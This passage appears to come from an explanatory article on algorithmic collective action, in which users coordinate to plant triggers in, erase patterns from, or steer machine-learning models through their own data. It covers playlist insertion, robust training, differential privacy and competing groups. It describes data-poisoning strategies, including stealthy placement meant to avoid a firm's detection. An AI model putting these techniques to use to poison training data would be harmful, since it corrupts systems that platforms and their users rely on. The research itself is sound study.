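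Data that could steer the model may also not exist. If the collective makes up 1 percent of users, its members' gradient must be 99 times the outsiders', plus the pull towards the target. The theorem assumes that members can achieve this everywhere on the straight line from the starting model to θ*, which is plausible only if the outsiders' gradients stay small along the whole line. The 2023 experiments covered only planting a signal, so it remains unknown whether real resumes or videos could produce the gradients that steering requires.

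## What can stop a collective from succeeding

The guarantees for planting, erasing and steering assume that there is a single collective, that its members all do as they agreed, and that the firm trains its model in the usual way. Since 2024, researchers have tested what happens when these assumptions fail.

### No control over the final input

Freelancers who use a dash as their signal can add it to any resume they want the model to tag. In other systems, members can't edit the inputs for which they hope to change the model's output. For example, fans of a little-known artist can edit their own playlists but not those of the listeners they want to reach.

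Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied this case using a recommender that the music service Deezer had deployed to all its users. It takes the first songs of a playlist and suggests others to follow. The researchers trained it on 980,000 playlists from Spotify and gave the collective a random sample of 10 to 20,000 of these playlists. Members inserted the same new song once into each of their playlists and changed nothing else.

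The song's position mattered a great deal. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, and it recommends only a fixed number of top-ranked songs. A song just below the cut-off is not recommended, so members do better to raise it above the cut-off in a few contexts than to raise it slightly in many.

One way to do this is to put the new song right after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the dataset appear only once, so the new song has almost no competition there. The other way is to pool the members' playlists and put the new song directly before the song that occurs most often. Members then repeat this with the playlists that don't contain that popular song. The model tends to represent the contexts before a popular song similarly, so the insertions reinforce each other.

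Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured *amplification*, the share of test playlists that receive the song as a recommendation divided by the share of training playlists that members altered. Using the rare-song method, collectives with less than 0.01 percent of the training data reached an amplification of up to 25, which means the song got about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with the same number of appearances. With about 200 playlists, the method gave an amplification of about 23, while placing the song at random positions gave zero. The popular-song method worked better for larger groups, with an amplification of about 10 for a collective with 2 percent of the training data.

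Even with these multiples, the song reaches only a minority of listeners. Sixty playlists with an amplification of 25 bring it to about 0.15 percent of listeners, and a 2 percent collective brings it to about 20 percent. This could still transform an unknown artist's career, but it is far less than the near-total control the freelancers had over resumes with their mark.

The rare-song method also requires members to know how common each song is in the firm's data, which they can estimate from public information. A collective of 1 percent that used 2024 stream counts kept more than 85 percent of the amplification it would have had with full information, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A collective of 0.1 percent kept about half.

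Every recommendation the song gains is one that another song loses. The losses were spread across songs of all popularity levels, and no artist suffered disproportionately. Even for collectives above 3 percent, fewer than 15 percent of the new recommendations displaced a song relevant to the listener. But the method isn't restricted to struggling artists, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a popular artist could use it to widen the gap between them.

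Later work suggests that a good strategy needn't be hard to compute. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a game-theoretic study of recommenders, gives a procedure that uses only arithmetic, provided users share enough information with each other.

### How the firm trains its model

A firm concerned about minorities may use distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods designed to perform well on the groups a model serves worst, instead of giving every data point equal weight. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) showed that these methods can wrongly treat a collective as one of those groups.

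One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a first classifier, multiplies the weight of every example it got wrong by λ, and then trains a second classifier. Let E be the first classifier's error rate on all examples and E_C its error rate on the collective's examples. The collective then has an *effective size* of

α_eff = α · (λE_C + 1 − E_C)/(λE + 1 − E).

A larger collective can end up with less weight than a smaller one. Suppose λ is 20 and E is 10 percent. A collective of 5 percent may be too small for the first classifier to learn its mark. If the classifier gets 80 percent of the members' examples wrong, the collective's effective size is about 28 percent. A collective of 20 percent may be large enough for the first classifier to learn its mark. If the classifier then gets only 2 percent of the members' examples wrong, the collective's effective size is less than 10 percent.

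Ben-Dov and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, where members changed some pixels by an amount too small to see. Small collectives did better against Just Train Twice and a similar method than against ordinary training. The advantage reversed once the collective made up about 20 percent of the synthetic data or 10 percent of the photographs. A large collective facing a firm that uses these methods might do better if only some of its members acted. The paper's theoretical guarantee on success builds on the uncorrected 2023 formula, but the effective size and the experiments do not depend on it.

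A third method, CVaR-DRO, keeps changing which parts of the data it emphasizes. The firm therefore has to choose when to stop training, usually by checking accuracy on a separate validation set. In a test on bird photographs with a collective of 30 percent, the collective's success varied sharply from one epoch to the next. When the validation set contained none of the collective's data, stopping at the highest validation accuracy reduced its success to zero. A firm that validates on data it has collected itself could therefore block a collective without looking for one. With ordinary training, the validation set made little difference.

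Even in ordinary training, gradient descent tends to learn simple patterns first and may overlook complicated ones. In one synthetic dataset, a simple feature predicted the label, and so did a complicated pattern of bands in a second feature. The collective planted its mark in the second feature and did better as the number of bands grew, because the model increasingly ignored the bands and they interfered less with the mark.

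Altering a feature that the model makes little use of can also hurt the collective. In another experiment, each example combined a photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten digit, and the collective altered the photograph. When the digit alone was enough to predict the label, the model made little use of the photograph and failed to pick up the collective's mark. Members who can't see the model would struggle to know which effect to expect. The safest choice is probably a simple mark, like the freelancers' dash. In a third experiment, a mark in a simple feature needed fewer members when the real pattern was more complicated.

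These studies measure a collective's size as a share of the data, but research published in 2025 by Anthropic and British partners suggests that the number of altered documents matters more than their share in large language models.

### Private training

A firm may also limit how much any one person's data can affect its model. The standard definition is *differential privacy*. Take two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set R of possible models. A training procedure M is differentially private if

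Pr{M(d) ∈ R} ≤ e^b · Pr{M(d′) ∈ R} + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and b is the privacy budget. (Most authors write the budget as ε, but it has nothing to do with the classifier's suboptimality.) A smaller budget means stronger privacy. With a budget of 1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 2.7. With a budget of 15, the factor is more than three million.

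In practice, the firm clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise at every training step. The privacy budget in the formal guarantee grows in proportion to the group's size, so the guarantee hardly restricts a large collective. The clipping and noise can still weaken the collective's signal.

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested the feature–label strategy on four datasets with budgets from 1 to 15. On all four, the collective needed more members for near-perfect success when the budget was tighter.

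They also extended the theory of steering. Without noise, a collective that can carry out the strategy gets as close to its target model as it likes. With noise, the guarantee never brings the distance below roughly

σCD/(mB),

however long training lasts. Here σ is the noise level, m is the size of the smallest batch of examples, D grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and B is the strength of the collective's pull, which is proportional to its size. Doubling the collective halves this distance.

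The result assumes that members can cancel the outsiders' gradient, and gradient clipping makes this much harder. If each person's gradient is clipped to a maximum length of C, a collective of 1 percent of the population can cancel the outsiders' average gradient only where the length of that average is at most C/99.

Privacy costs the firm accuracy, but the amount varies widely. With gradients clipped at their median length, Solanki and colleagues measured the following:

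| Data | No privacy | Budget of 15 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Resumes (individual skill decisions) | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 80% |

They conclude that firms can't use privacy to prevent significant influence without making their own models uncompetitive. This is convincing for the photographs but not for the bank data, where the strictest privacy budget lowered performance by only two percentage points. On resumes, even the loosest budget lowered performance by ten points, and tightening it lowered performance no further.

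Members may also want some privacy, because it makes them harder to identify. Solanki and colleagues use a simple model to weigh this protection against the effort of recruiting enough people to overcome the noise. In this model, the collective prefers an intermediate privacy budget, but its exact value depends on constants the researchers chose arbitrarily.

### Other collectives

A second group on the same platform can ruin a collective's plan by accident. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* tested this on the resume task, with each group inserting its own character every 20 words. In the worst case, groups that succeeded almost completely alone had their success rates fall to nearly 25 percent when both acted.

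Groups could still conflict when they chose different characters. Two of the characters never appeared in ordinary resumes, and the software that splits text into tokens treated them as identical. The groups were therefore unknowingly using the same mark to push for different labels, and one group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. Another pair of characters, which occasionally appeared in ordinary resumes, caused no such conflict, and at low participation the second group even helped. When both groups wanted the same label, using different characters did no noticeable harm.

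Groups can also hinder each other in a recommender system. In simulations with film ratings, two groups that each promoted their own films helped each other, but a group promoting films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even though the researchers had chosen groups with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

Battiloro and colleagues worked out conditions for help and harm. Take M collectives of equal size with a combined share ᾱ of the data, and let p be the fraction of each group's altered data that lands on a particular marked point. Let κ be the resistance there, which combines outsiders' support for other labels, the classifier's imperfections and sampling error. If all the groups plant the same label on the same mark, they have a guarantee at that point when

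ᾱp > κ,

just as one large group would. If their marks don't overlap, each group is on its own and needs (ᾱ/M)p > κ. If they plant different labels on the same mark, none has a guarantee unless outsiders already favour its label. Four groups of 1 percent therefore count as one group of 4 percent, as four separate groups of 1 percent, or for nothing.

Simulations tested four groups that shared a mark and together made up 40 percent of 500,000 users. When the groups were similar in size and chose the same target label, their average guaranteed success was 0.97. When groups of similar size chose different labels, it was close to zero. When one group was dominant and the other three were tiny, the average was only 0.25, even though all four chose the same label. The 0.25 is misleading as a forecast because groups with the same mark and label succeed or fail together. The three small groups had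 too little data to prove that they would succeed.

A group also needs to know something about the other groups to calculate its guarantee. If it knows only their total size, it has to assume that they all oppose it. Battiloro and colleagues suggest that the platform or a trusted intermediary could publish the total conflict at each mark without revealing any group's plan.

Poor coordination within a group has a similar effect. Karan and colleagues found that a collective of 0.25 percent in which 10 percent of members made mistakes did better than one twice as large in which 40 percent made mistakes.

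### Whether people join

A plan that would work can still fail because too few people take part. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that members of large groups tend to leave the effort to others if they will share in the benefit anyway. Hardt and colleagues express this as a condition. Let full success be worth 1 to a member, let c be the cost of taking part, and let γ be the share of the benefit that outsiders also receive. A member gets S(α) − c and an outsider gets γS(α), so it pays to join if

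S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once success exceeds 0.4. If outsiders get 90 percent of the benefit, success would have to exceed 2, which is impossible, so joining is never worthwhile.

Until the group is large enough to reach a success of 0.4, each person does better by staying out, so the first recruits are the hardest to find. After that, everyone does better by joining. Recruitment is easier with a strategy whose success rises steeply at a small size, because an organiser has to persuade only a few people to join before it is in their interest.

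A drawback of planted marks, though, is that once the model has learned to respond to the dash, any freelancer who hears about it can use it, which pushes γ towards 1. Members could keep the mark secret, but this would make recruiting harder.

In 2019, some drivers for the delivery company DoorDash began a campaign called #DeclineNow to refuse orders below a minimum payment. They put pressure on the platform that assigns their work by refusing orders rather than by altering training data. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modelled the campaign mathematically in *Decline Now* and found that its success depends on how many spare drivers there are. If drivers are scarce, the platform has few others to offer a refused order to, but if there are too many, someone else takes it and the driver who refused loses the income. Beyond a certain surplus, participants' earnings fall faster than those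 of other drivers as the surplus grows. The researchers suggest organising in shifts, so that fewer drivers are available at once.

### How the firm might respond

The 2023 model leaves out the firm's response, and later studies cover it only in part. A delivery company that keeps more drivers than it needs weakens any campaign by drivers to refuse orders, whether or not it intends to. Sigg and colleagues say this effect explains practices on real platforms.

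For platforms that learn from data, the closest thing to a model of the firm's choice is the cost calculation by Solanki and colleagues. The firm picks the privacy budget b that minimises

v/b + N(e^b − 1)H,

where v measures how much it loses from inaccurate predictions, N is the number of users, and H is the most harm that a data leak could do to one of them. The formula has no term for what a collective costs the firm, so it can't predict how the firm would react on discovering one. The researchers found no specific evidence of firms using privacy as a shield against collectives, but they warn that a firm could use it as a pretext.

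None of these studies models a firm that searches for coordinated data and removes it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave defences to future work. A planted character might be very easy to defend against. A small group can succeed with it when hardly anyone else uses it, but then the firm can also delete it from every resume with almost no loss of accuracy. The playlist strategy is probably safer. An extra song in a playlist looks like ordinary fandom and barely affects the quality of recommendations, so the firm is less likely to notice it and has less reason to intervene.
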